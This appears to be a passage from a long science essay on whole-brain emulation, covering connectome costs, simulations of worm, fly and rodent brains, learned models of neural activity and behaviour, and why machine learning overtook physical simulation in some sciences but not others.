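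In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of a complete mouse connectome. According to Schons's report of the estimate, imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron, and the project could take up to 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Schons, put the cost of proofreading at "upwards of $1 billion", which is vaguer and possibly much lower.

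Newer techniques could reduce these costs. Expansion microscopy uses a polymer to swell brain tissue up to about 20 times its original width. An ordinary light microscope can then show synapses, and fluorescent labels can mark particular proteins. The nonprofit E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, which helps software match separated pieces of the same cell. Google's PATHFINDER checks whether a traced neuron has a plausible shape, and its developers report an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed. Schons thinks these advances could make a mouse connectome possible in about five years for $100 million, although later in the same essay he estimates the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions.

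A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so its connectome would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron and about $1 billion at one cent per neuron. Proofreading a rodent neuron currently costs about $1,000. If that cost fell at the average rate since 1986, it would take nearly 90 years to reach one cent. PATHFINDER's reported gain, if it holds on other data, would equal more than 30 years of progress at that rate.

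### The worm

No model reproduces the full behaviour of *C. elegans*, forty years after White and colleagues published its wiring. The worm ought to be the easiest animal to emulate, because it has only about 300 neurons, arranged in much the same way in every individual, and any modern computer can run a model of them.

The OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, combines simulated neurons with a simulated body. Researchers had measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project borrowed values from other animals. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the neurons move the body, but the body sends no sensory signals back. The simulated worm can crawl, but it can't yet follow a smell, seek a comfortable temperature or learn.

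BAAIWorm, published in 2024, added this feedback. It models 136 neurons at roughly level 5, with many compartments each and 14 types of ion channel. The team checked five of these neurons against direct electrical recordings and gave the rest parameters according to their function. The team then adjusted synapse strengths until the correlations between neurons' activity closely resembled those in calcium recordings. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as a real one does. But more than half of the worm's neurons are missing, and the fitted synapse strengths could be wrong even where the activity matches the recordings.

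A map of synapses also leaves out some of the worm's signals. Randi and colleagues activated individual neurons with light and measured how others responded, across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release substances that reach cells they have no synapses with. Many of these substances are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can act for seconds or hours. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can also vary between individual worms, so a model that combines data from several worms may not match any real one.

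Schons argues that critics read too much into this failure, because a worm is unusually hard to record. It twists as it crawls, and the best recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons. The difficulty of recording explains much of the shortage of data, but neuropeptides act in human brains too. Haspel and colleagues have proposed stimulating every neuron in the worm and measuring the effects on the others. Such experiments could determine which connections matter, since many settings of a model can fit passive recordings equally well.

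### Simulating cortex without a wiring map

The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland tried to model mammalian cortex in detail before anyone had mapped its wiring. Its most significant recent model covers part of a rat's cortex that handles touch, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The team filled this region with realistically shaped neurons at measured densities. It placed synapses where the neurons' branches came close together, then removed many to match the synapse density found in experiments. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this makes the wiring only statistically realistic. Two neurons in a real brain may touch without connecting, for reasons that depend on their types or history.

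The model's activity resembled recordings from living animals, including responses to simulated whisker movements. Different combinations of synapses and ion channels can produce similar activity, so this resemblance is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. For example, Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute tuned a model of mouse visual cortex until its neurons fired much as real ones did. Rimehaug and colleagues later found that the model's pattern of electrical currents was wrong, and had to change its connections to correct it.

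Henry Markram, who founded Blue Brain, also led the creation of the European Union's Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 and aimed to simulate a human brain within a decade. After many neuroscientists protested that this was premature, the project turned towards databases and computing tools. It ended in 2023 without meeting its original goal.

Other researchers have since run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They estimated the wiring from scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. After fitting, the model's activity correlated at 0.75 with brain-scan signals across the cortex. This showed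 that computers can simulate a network of that size, but the model can't be an emulation of the scanned brain because most of its wiring was guesswork.

### The fruit fly

For the fruit fly, modellers have the wiring that Blue Brain lacked. The FlyWire project traced about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses in an adult brain, which took 33 person-years of proofreading. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a level 4 model of some 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. In outline, a spike in one neuron affects another by

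effect = W × s × n,

where n is the number of synapses between them, s is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is the strength of a single synapse. If a neuron receives spikes through ten excitatory synapses and four inhibitory ones at the same moment, the net effect is 6W.

The team fitted only one number, W, which is the same throughout the brain. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on feeding and grooming in real flies. The model was right in 91% of 164 cases. Because only one number was fitted, this is strong evidence that wiring alone determines much of what these circuits do. But many of the tests were only of whether a neuron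 was necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, which is much easier to predict than the timing of its spikes.

The model also omits gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons, and treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary excitation. Its neurons are silent unless stimulated. Schons points out that it doesn't fly, socialise, learn or sing.

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems presented a fly brain model connected to a simulated body. A body allows more demanding tests, because each movement changes what the simulated fly senses next. But the 91% result comes from the earlier model without a body, so it doesn't measure how well the model with a body behaves. Lifelike movement isn't strong evidence of emulation, because Vaxenburg and colleagues had already trained an ordinary artificial neural network, not a model of the fly's brain, to make a simulated fly walk and fly like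 a real one.

The FlyWire map also leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the insect counterpart of a spinal cord. A fly's legs and wings depend on circuits there, so a body attached to a FlyWire model needs some other controller to coordinate them. To show that the brain model itself produces a behaviour, researchers would have to silence the same neurons in the model and in living flies and check whether the movements change in the same way. Berg and colleagues have mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, about 166,000 neurons, which could make a more complete model possible.

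### How synapses change

A brain changes as it works. Some changes last for milliseconds or seconds, as when a synapse weakens briefly after repeated use, and Sandberg and Bostrom allow for these with one to three extra variables per synapse. Other changes can last for hours or days, and neuroscientists think they underlie memory. Modellers often describe them with a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If the sending neuron fires a time Δt before the receiving one, the synapse's strength w rises by

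Δw = A exp(−Δt/τ),

and if the sending neuron fires second, w falls by a similar formula. With τ at 20 milliseconds, two spikes 20 milliseconds apart change the synapse about 37% as much as two that nearly coincide. This simple rule misses known effects of firing rate and of bursts of spikes, so researchers have proposed more complicated ones.

A scan of a dead brain can't show which learning rule a synapse follows. In the notation x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), the images record part of the brain's state x at one moment, but how a synapse learns is part of f, the rule that produces the next state. Two synapses of the same size and strength might contain different proteins, so that an experience strengthens one and leaves the other unchanged. Researchers can't scan the brain again later to see what changed, because slicing destroys it.

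The missing rules are also hard to learn from living tissue, because researchers would have to follow the same synapses for hours or days while measuring the spikes and molecules that alter them. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data on these synaptic changes even in young zebrafish, whose transparent brains are among the easiest to observe.

Without these rules, a model would fall short of the roadmap's definition of success, which requires a human emulation to have the full human capacity to learn. Zanichelli and colleagues leave long-term plasticity out of their computing estimates and acknowledge that the resulting models could not form new memories. Such a model of a person might hold a conversation but have no lasting memory of it. A wrong learning rule could be worse than none, because small errors would accumulate with each experience and might overwrite the memories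 the scan had preserved.

One possible solution is to work out the rules for each type of synapse in small animals and tissue slices, find the proteins that go with each rule, and look for those proteins in the scanned brain. Researchers have used expansion microscopy to label more than 20 proteins in one sample of mouse brain, but Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels. The roadmap suggests training an animal before scanning it and checking whether the emulation remembers. This would test only old memories, so researchers would also have to teach the emulation something new and compare its progress with a living animal's.

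### Dates and costs for mouse and human

Schons thinks researchers could accurately emulate a brain of fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young zebrafish's, within three to eight years for around $100 million. If that succeeds, his optimistic estimate is a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would delay a human emulation to close to 2100 at the latest.

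Schons's optimistic date agrees with the roadmap's "before mid-century", but he reached it differently. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated when enough computing would be affordable, whereas Schons estimates how long it will take to collect the data and learn to use it. His budget for a human emulation looks low even by his own figures, because he puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion at current equipment prices. A complete emulation for tens of billions would need much cheaper equipment.

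Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not preserve any one person's memories or personality. They could still meet the roadmap's standard for a typical human brain if they could learn. He doubts that AI will shorten the whole project as much as it has shortened proofreading, because laboratories must still preserve, stain and image tissue, and a delay in one step can hold up later ones.

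## Learned models of brain activity and human behaviour

An emulation needs measurements of neurons and synapses that researchers can't yet make in most brains. Researchers can train a learned model on existing data, such as recordings of neurons or people's answers in experiments, without modelling each synapse. Such models now predict fairly well how neurons in mouse visual cortex respond to videos and what people choose in psychology experiments. It is harder to tell whether the models work the way the brain does, which affects how far anyone can trust their predictions in new situations.

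### A digital twin of mouse visual cortex

Before slicing the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, researchers in the MICrONS project recorded more than 70,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Researchers can no longer show that mouse new videos, so Wang, Fahey and colleagues built a "digital twin", a neural network that predicts how each recorded neuron would have responded to them (*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, 2025).

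The network receives the video along with the mouse's eye position, pupil size and running speed. It uses the eye position to work out what the mouse could see, and the other two measurements to allow for how alert and active it was. The largest part of the network, called the core, turns all this into a set of features h that change over time. The activity of neuron i is then roughly

rᵢ(t) ≈ wᵢ · h(xᵢ, yᵢ, t),

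where xᵢ and yᵢ mark the place in the visual field to which the neuron responds, and wᵢ is a list of 512 learned weights.

A single recording session provides about an hour of data, too little to train a good core. The team therefore trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. For each new mouse, it kept this core fixed and fitted only the smaller parts.

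Wang and colleagues scored the predictions by dividing their correlation with the recorded activity by the correlation that a perfect model could reach, given the noise in the recordings. In four new mice, the median score on unfamiliar natural videos passed 0.65 with less than 30 minutes of training data per mouse. Networks trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. The twin of the MICrONS mouse scored between 0.58 and 0.76, depending on the recording session. A model that scores 0.65 accounts for roughly 42% (0.65²) of the predictable variation in a neuron's activity.

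The models also worked on kinds of image they had not been trained on, including moving dots, flashing spots and drifting striped patches. For the striped patches, the median score passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of recordings from the new mouse as it watched natural video. Neuroscientists often describe a visual neuron by the angle of line that excites it most. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference, the model's estimate of this angle was typically within 4 degrees of the measurement.

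The learned weights also contain some information about anatomy. A simple classifier given only wᵢ picked the neuron's correct cell type from 11 options 32% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. Another MICrONS study, *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, found that neurons with similar responses to natural videos tend to be connected, so a good model of the responses also gives weak evidence about the wiring.

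However, the neurons in the twin don't influence one another, because the network calculates each one's activity separately from the core. If an experimenter silenced one neuron, none of the others would change, whereas in a real cortex many would. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the twin is a simulation and not an emulation. It also covers only part of the visual system, in mice that watched passively with their heads held still.

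### Forecasting activity across a zebrafish brain

The twin predicts how neurons respond to a video. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) instead tests how well models predict a brain's future activity from its past. Its data come from 71,721 neurons in a larval zebrafish, recorded for about two hours at one image of the brain every 0.9 seconds, while the fish saw nine kinds of visual display. A model receives either 4 or 256 images (about four seconds or four minutes) and forecasts the next 32 (about 29 seconds). Its score is the average absolute difference between the predicted and recorded activity.

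The team compared several learned models with two simple baselines. One repeats each neuron's recent average. The other looks up the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the display. The learned models mostly did better than both, but with only four seconds of context their advantage faded, and just 53 of 120 runs beat the lookup baseline at 29 seconds ahead. With four minutes of context, the lookup baseline was no longer competitive.

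The researchers also kept one display, which varied the light on the fish's left and right, out of training. The best model for short contexts was a network that works directly on the three-dimensional video of the brain. On the new display, it kept its advantage only for the first predicted image, 0.9 seconds ahead. Another model, which relied on information about the display, did poorly on the new one.

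Several of the models predict each neuron from its own past alone. With four minutes of context, one was about as accurate as networks that could use information from the whole brain. Lueckmann and colleagues take this as a sign that current methods underuse the links between neurons. A model in which no neuron affects any other can therefore be among the best on this benchmark, so a good score is very weak evidence of emulation.

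AI systems have since improved the forecasts. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues used a language model to write and revise forecasting programs, and the result beat all the original models at every forecast distance except one step ahead. *Aster* (2026) describes another automated search that matched the best human-designed model at one step, with 190 times less computation. Nobody knows how much further the error can fall, because some of the brain's activity is random or depends on smells, sounds and other inputs that the researchers didn't record.

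ZAPBench also accepts simulations, but its first results came only from learned models and simple baselines, so they can't show whether learned models have overtaken simulation in forecasting whole-brain activity.

### Fixed wiring and learned parameters in the fly

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used training to find the numbers that a wiring map leaves out. Their hybrid model covers the part of a fruit fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The voltage V of neuron i follows

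τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Rᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ Nᵢⱼ max(Vⱼ, 0).

As in Shiu and colleagues' fly model, Nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, and sᵢⱼ is +1 or −1. The researchers inferred the signs from the chemicals and receptors each cell type uses. Training sets the remaining values: how quickly the neuron responds (τᵢ), its resting voltage (Rᵢ) and the strength of a single synapse (αᵢⱼ). Neurons of the same type share these values, so the model has only 734 learned numbers for its 1.5 million connections. Without the wiring map, the team would have had to estimate well over a million.

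The researchers trained the model to estimate from video which way each part of the scene was moving, without using any recordings of neurons. A small extra network translated the model's activity into an answer. It received only the activity at one moment, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best at the task with 26 published studies of real flies.

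Some neurons in the fly's visual system respond to light getting brighter and others to it getting darker. The median prediction from the model's ten versions was right for all 32 cell types in which experiments had established the preference. The model also identified T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors, and predicted that the cells feeding into them would not prefer any direction. Some of its predictions were wrong, including the response of a cell type called Tm4 to brief flashes.

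Both the wiring and the training were necessary. With the correct wiring but random values for the other parameters, the model still predicted which cells prefer brightening or darkening, but it did poorly on the direction of motion. With training but only a rough map of which cell types connect, it predicted neural activity poorly. The Shiu model of the fly brain had shown that wiring and one fitted number can predict a lot about feeding and grooming. Training helps more with motion detection because it depends on the relative timing of signals, which a wiring map doesn't show.

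Wiring and task together did not determine every mechanism in the model. One type of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. The 50 trained versions of the model fell into three groups, in which this cell preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion or had no preference. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct group's error was less than half a percent below that of the group that preferred downward motion. A single measurement of the cell in a living fly would identify the correct group, and would also select the versions with the correct responses in two of the cell types that feed into it.

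Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their method works best when each neuron connects to few others, because there are fewer ways for such a network to do a task. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, by training copies that were given the same connections but not their strengths. The median correlation between the activity of matching neurons was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Adding even noisy measurements of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case, which suggests that better scans could partly replace training.

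### A simulated fish with known wiring

Researchers usually can't check whether a model has found the true mechanism of a brain circuit, because they don't know the mechanism. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) avoided this problem by using a simulated zebrafish in which they knew every connection. They recorded 36 units of its visual circuit every millisecond, without noise, and had an AI system search for programs that forecast the activity. They used three patterns of visual motion for training and testing, and held back a fourth.

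The best program's error on the three familiar patterns was just over a tenth of that of standard forecasting networks. Its accuracy fell sharply on the fourth pattern. It had made little use of the connections from one group of neurons to the next, and instead predicted the second group's activity from that group's own past activity.

The researchers then told the AI system which units connect, but not how strongly or whether they excite or inhibit. The best program from this second search also worked on the fourth pattern, and it recovered the signs and relative strengths of the connections. Its error in the effective connections was more than 30 times smaller than the first program's. The researchers also told the system about the circuit's overall organisation and the role of its inputs, so the improvement can't be attributed to the wiring diagram alone. A real brain is much larger and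 noisier than this circuit, and a recording would miss parts of it.

In another test, the team ran the true circuit without its visual input. Its activity died away, and it predicted future activity less accurately than repeating the recent average did. A benchmark that leaves out inputs that drive the neurons can therefore rank the correct mechanism below a trivial guess. This is a concern for ZAPBench, where models can use information about the visual display but not about the fish's other senses.

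### Centaur and human choices

Behaviour is much easier to record than neural activity. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They made it by further training Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. The experiments included gambling, memory and learning tasks. At each step, the model received the instructions and everything the participant had seen and done so far, and predicted the participant's next choice.

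The team scored Centaur on participants it had not trained on, using the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of 64% (e^(−0.44)), compared with 57% (e^(−0.56)) for the psychologists' models. It did better than those models in all but one of the experiments the team compared. It also kept its lead when the researchers changed a task's cover story, for instance from spaceships to magic carpets.

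Critics doubt that Centaur works like a mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people manage about seven. Researchers at Zhejiang University replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order to give one fixed answer. Centaur often still matched the participants' original choices, which suggests that it had learned patterns in the transcripts and made little use of the instructions.

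*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, by Namazova and colleagues, points to a weakness in how Centaur is scored. Centaur is normally given a person's real earlier choices when it predicts the next one. Someone who has picked the left-hand option nine times will probably pick it again, and a model can learn this without capturing why the person prefers it. When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur take part in experiments by itself, using its own earlier choices as input, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. Weather models have the same difficulty when they use their own forecasts as input, but meteorologists routinely score them under those conditions.

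### Language-model copies of individuals

Centaur predicts how people behave in general, and distinguishes individuals only by data from the current experiment. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to copy particular people. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person would.

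On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, the copies gave the same answer as the original person 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Copies based only on demographic details scored 0.71, so the interview helped. The copies matched people less well in economic games, with a normalised correlation of 0.66.

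This measure can overstate how well a copy captures an individual. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a question, and people repeat their own answers 81% of the time. A program that predicts yes for everyone would have a normalised accuracy of 0.70/0.81, or 0.86, without using any information about individuals. The copies' lead over the demographic versions shows that they did capture something about each person, but it may not have been very detailed. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview at random, the score fell only to 0.79.

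A team at Columbia University later built copies of about 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 survey questions. On held-back questions, the copies matched the originals 72% of the time, or 88% as often as people matched their own answers when asked again. Tianyi Peng and colleagues then tested copies of this kind in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and the copy's was only about 0.2, and the copies' answers varied less than people's. The detailed personal data helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a given person's exact answers.

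### What a diary leaves out

Zanichelli and colleagues would expect such limits, because they argue that a model trained on a diary has too little information to specify the brain that wrote it.

A rough calculation supports them. A million-word diary contains about 10⁷ bits, at a generous ten bits a word. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, so recording one bit about each would take ten million times as much information. Even if only one synapse in a thousand mattered to who the writer is, the diary would contain 10,000 times too little information.

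A useful copy could still be possible, because the model has sources other than the diary. Human brains have a great deal in common, and a language model has already learned much about people from other texts, so the diary only has to supply what is particular to the writer. The mouse twin benefits in the same way, since a core trained on eight mice more than halved the data needed to model a ninth.

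General knowledge can't fill every gap, though. Let M be a childhood memory, D the diary and C the writer's general circumstances, such as age and home town, which the diary reveals. If the memory left no other trace in the diary, then

P(M | D) = P(M | C),

and the best the model can do is guess what a person in those circumstances would remember. Better training makes the guess more plausible but no more likely to be the writer's own memory. Many memories do leave indirect traces. Someone who was bitten by a dog might write about avoiding parks, and a good model could infer the bite. The argument is therefore strongest for facts that never affected anything in the record.

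Longer and more varied records shrink this gap. An interviewer can ask about childhood directly, and a lifetime of messages, photographs and voice recordings would contain far more than a diary. But results for interview-based copies suggest that extra material soon does little to improve predictions of ordinary opinions, and those tests didn't measure whether a copy could supply facts that only the original person would know.

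### From diaries to brain recordings

Recordings of neurons have far more bandwidth. The ZAPBench recording contains about 565 million measurements of a single small fish. But in the simulated zebrafish, the AI system inferred the wrong mechanism even from a complete and noiseless recording, so the amount of data can't be the only problem.

Another problem is that neurons often act together. Suppose the input to a neuron is w₁A + w₂B, where A and B are the activities of two other neurons. If A and B are equal throughout the recording, the data determine only the sum w₁ + w₂. Strengths of 5 and 0 fit exactly as well as 2 and 3, however long the recording lasts. If an experimenter silences B, the input stays the same with the first pair of strengths but drops with the second, so the experiment can tell them apart. Stimulating every neuron in the worm, as proposed, would provide experiments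 of this kind.

The diary argument still applies to memory in nearly its original form. If an animal never uses a memory during the recording, the synapses that store it may have no visible effect on the recorded activity. A scan of the synapses could in principle capture the memory anyway, because it records the stored state directly. In humans, today's single-cell recordings cover so few neurons, for so short a time, that they leave out even more than a diary does.

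The most promising evidence comes from adding a wiring map to a learned model, as was done for the fly and the simulated fish. The ZAPBench fish should provide a harder test, because researchers are mapping the wiring of the same animal whose activity they recorded. In February 2026, Google's researchers described the map's release as upcoming.

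## Why learning won in some cases and not in others

Data is one of several possible reasons why learned models overtook simulation in some fields and not in others. AlphaFold's developers started with an archive that laboratories had spent decades building, whereas brain researchers still lack a dataset that pairs an animal's full wiring with its activity. The table compares the cases, and its fifth column covers accuracy, computing, the range of questions a method can answer, and reliability on unfamiliar cases.

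| Question asked | Training data | Agreed score | Simulation's main source of error | Who leads | What physics still supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape does a protein fold into? | Laboratory structures and related sequences | CASP, a blind contest | Force field; runs too short to find the shape | Learned: accuracy, computing. Simulation: range. Unclear: unfamiliar cases | Geometry in the network's design |
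| How long does a protein spend in each shape? | Mostly simulations, plus measured stabilities | None | Force field; short runs | Learned: computing. Simulation: range, unfamiliar cases. Unclear: accuracy | Most of the training data |
| How tightly does a drug bind? | Published measurements | Several test sets, with conflicting results | Force field; short runs | Learned: computing. Simulation: range, and accuracy in most tests. Unclear: unfamiliar cases | Closer checks on promising drugs |
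| What will the weather be over the next two weeks? | Reanalysis | Routine checks against later weather | Formulas for clouds and other small processes | Learned: computing, and accuracy for most variables. Simulation: range. Disputed: unfamiliar cases | Training data and starting conditions |
| What forces act on the atoms in a molecule? | DFT calculations | Error relative to DFT | DFT's approximate exchange-correlation term | Learned: computing. DFT: accuracy, range, unfamiliar cases | Training data and the equations of motion |
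| How does a fluid move in a test problem? | Output of conventional solvers | Error relative to a solver | Coarse grids | Simulation: accuracy, range, unfamiliar cases. Computing: depends on the flow | Training data and correct answers |
| How does a human cell respond to an altered gene? | Gene-alteration experiments | Disputed | No usable simulation exists | Neither; simple statistics rival the networks | Very little |
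| What will a brain's neurons do? | Recordings of neurons | ZAPBench for one fish; none for emulations | Unmeasured properties of neurons and synapses | No fair comparison yet | Wiring maps, in hybrid models |

### Skipping the path

AlphaFold is the best example of a learned model that predicts the endpoint directly, in this case a protein's folded structure. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) compared the intermediate shapes that AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs produce while making a prediction with experimental data on folding. The test set had 170 proteins, of which 90 fold without a stable intermediate state and 80 pass through one or more (*Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics*, 2026). The programs' intermediate shapes contained some information about the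 folding route, but predicted it less well than a trivial classifier that used features such as the length of the chain. The programs evidently didn't need to get the folding route right to predict the final structure accurately.

Weather fits this explanation less well, because forecasters want to predict each day along the way. GraphCast does predict the states in between, but it reaches day ten in 40 steps, whereas a physics model with ten-minute steps would need 1,440. Learned potentials don't reduce the number of steps, but they avoid the work of calculating how the electrons behave. *World Models* (2026), a survey, accordingly treats both weather models and learned potentials as models of how a system changes.

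In each of these cases, the network skips slow intermediate work, such as computing time steps, electrons or a whole folding route. This explains the savings in computing better than it explains accuracy. The network that predicted air pressure on a car did not compute the airflow at all, and its average error was at least 12%.

### A large, uniform archive

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said that a problem suited to AI has a huge number of possible solutions, a clear measure to optimise, and either lots of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Protein structure prediction had about 170,000 measured structures in a common format, and weather prediction had the ERA5 dataset.

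Proteins also provide something close to a controlled test of this explanation. Laboratories have archived many final structures, but *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* reports a lack of experimental structures for folding intermediates. The same networks predict final structures well but folding pathways badly. The result also fits the previous explanation, since a network may skip the pathway simply because nobody has recorded it.

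A large dataset isn't enough for a learned model to win. Some cell models were trained on tens of millions of cells, far more examples than AlphaFold had, and still did no better than adding up the effects of single genes. The Protein Data Bank worked so well as training data because it came with an evolutionary record in related sequences. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (Outeiral, 2026) argues that AlphaFold's success rests mainly on this record, and that progress has slowed where the record has little to offer. The archive has grown from about 140,000 structures in 2018 to 240,000, and investment in the field has grown by orders of magnitude, but the gains have been modest.

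Drugs have no evolutionary relatives. Outeiral describes two versions of an experimental anti-inflammatory drug that differ by one methyl group (a carbon atom with its hydrogens), yet one is 250 times as potent as the other. If potency tracks binding, their binding energies differ by about 3.3 kcal/mol (0.596 × ln 250). Physics-based methods can estimate this difference fairly well, but models like AlphaFold can't even predict how the drug's position changes.

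This account doesn't easily explain why AlphaFold 2 also works well on newly designed proteins, which have no evolutionary history. Outeiral argues that designers choose simple, stable folds, which leave few shapes to search, and that the network has also learned to estimate how stable a shape is. The evolutionary record matters most when there are many possible shapes to search.

### A blind contest or shared score

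Protein structure prediction again gives the best support. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* presents CASP's blind tests, which began in 1994, as a model for other fields. When AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 across all CASP14 targets, nobody could attribute the result to a weak baseline or a leaked answer.

But CASP had been running for 24 years when the first AlphaFold entered. Outeiral recalls that accuracy barely changed between about 2000 and 2010. He also thinks the contest slowed progress in one respect, because groups withheld their advances until the next round, leaving others to rediscover them. A contest can also reward the wrong thing, as the Virtual Cell Challenge did when it rewarded exaggerated predictions.

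A shared score seems to help researchers recognise a breakthrough more than make one. Fluid-flow researchers had no such score, and many of them reported speed-ups that disappeared when measured against a better solver. For protein motion, Outeiral suspects that the lack of good reference data is a bigger obstacle than the methods.

### Errors in the equations

*Improved side-chain torsion potentials for the Amber ff99SB protein force field* calls the two weaknesses of molecular simulation the "sampling problem" (runs that are too short) and the "force field problem" (a wrong energy formula). A faster computer fixes only the first. Protein simulations support this explanation, because long runs did not improve most of the models in Raval and colleagues' *Refinement of protein structure homology models via long, all-atom molecular dynamics simulations* (2012).

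Quantum chemistry fits this explanation poorly. The Schrödinger equation is accurate enough for nearly all of chemistry, but chemists lack the computing power to solve it. *Position: The Inevitable Transition to Machine Learning in Quantum Chemistry* (Sargsyan and Hsu, 2026) points out that finding the lowest energy of a general quantum system is QMA-complete, which means that even a quantum computer probably can't do it efficiently. The paper accepts that this is a worst-case result and that ordinary molecules may be easier. Learned potentials succeeded here by copying density functional theory, including its errors, so their success can't come from better equations.

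In weather, the two kinds of failure are connected, because a shortage of computing leads to errors in the equations. Shipway, Bain and colleagues (2026), in *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate*, estimate that doubling the horizontal resolution takes roughly eight times the computing. Going from 9 km to 1 km would then take about 9³, or 729, times as much. Modellers don't have that much computing, so they use rough formulas for clouds.

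These rough formulas are also the part of simulation that most resembles learning. Sargsyan and Hsu call the traditional design of DFT functionals "hand-crafted machine learning". In 1993, Axel Becke fitted the three adjustable numbers in an influential functional to 116 data points. More fitting did not always make functionals describe the physics better. Sargsyan and Hsu cite a study of 128 functionals by Medvedev and colleagues, which found that energies kept getting more accurate, but electron densities were most accurate around 2000 and then got worse.

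In proteins, weather and chemistry, the weak part of the simulation was one that people had already fitted to limited data, and a network trained on more data could improve on it or bypass it. The equations for simple fluid flow have no such part, and networks have not beaten good solvers on accuracy there. This contrast is some of the best evidence for this explanation.

### Simulations as a source of data

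Most learned weather models train on the output of physics models, and chemistry depends on simulated data even more. In *Bitter Lessons in Chemistry*, Wagen (2023) noted that experimental datasets in chemistry rarely exceeded 100,000 points and that computed ones typically had 10 million or fewer. GPT-4, by comparison, reportedly trained on 10 trillion tokens of text. He argued that computers could produce chemical data limited almost only by money. Wagen was promoting his own company, Rowan, but within two years the computed dataset OMol25 had passed 140 million calculations.

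Simulated data let networks replace slow calculations with fast ones, but the gains in accuracy over simulation came from measurements, such as records of observed cyclones and measured protein stabilities. AlphaFold, for example, learned from laboratory structures, not from simulated folding. In fluid flow, unlimited simulated data has not made networks more accurate than the solvers. *Position: Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* (2024) warns that networks trained to stand in for simulations amplify confirmation bias.

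### "The Bitter Lesson"

Wagen took his title from Richard Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that can use ever more computing eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. His evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers programmed in what they knew about the subject, made progress for a while, and then lost to larger-scale search or learning.

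None of these examples is a physical simulation, and simulation doesn't clearly belong on either side. Anton used custom chips to run a massive simulation, much as Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used them to run a massive search. AlphaFold 2 took fairly little computing to train, about 50,000 hours on a single modern graphics processor by Outeiral's estimate, or $80,000 at 2026 prices. If more computing were enough to win, brute-force simulation should have done much better than it did.

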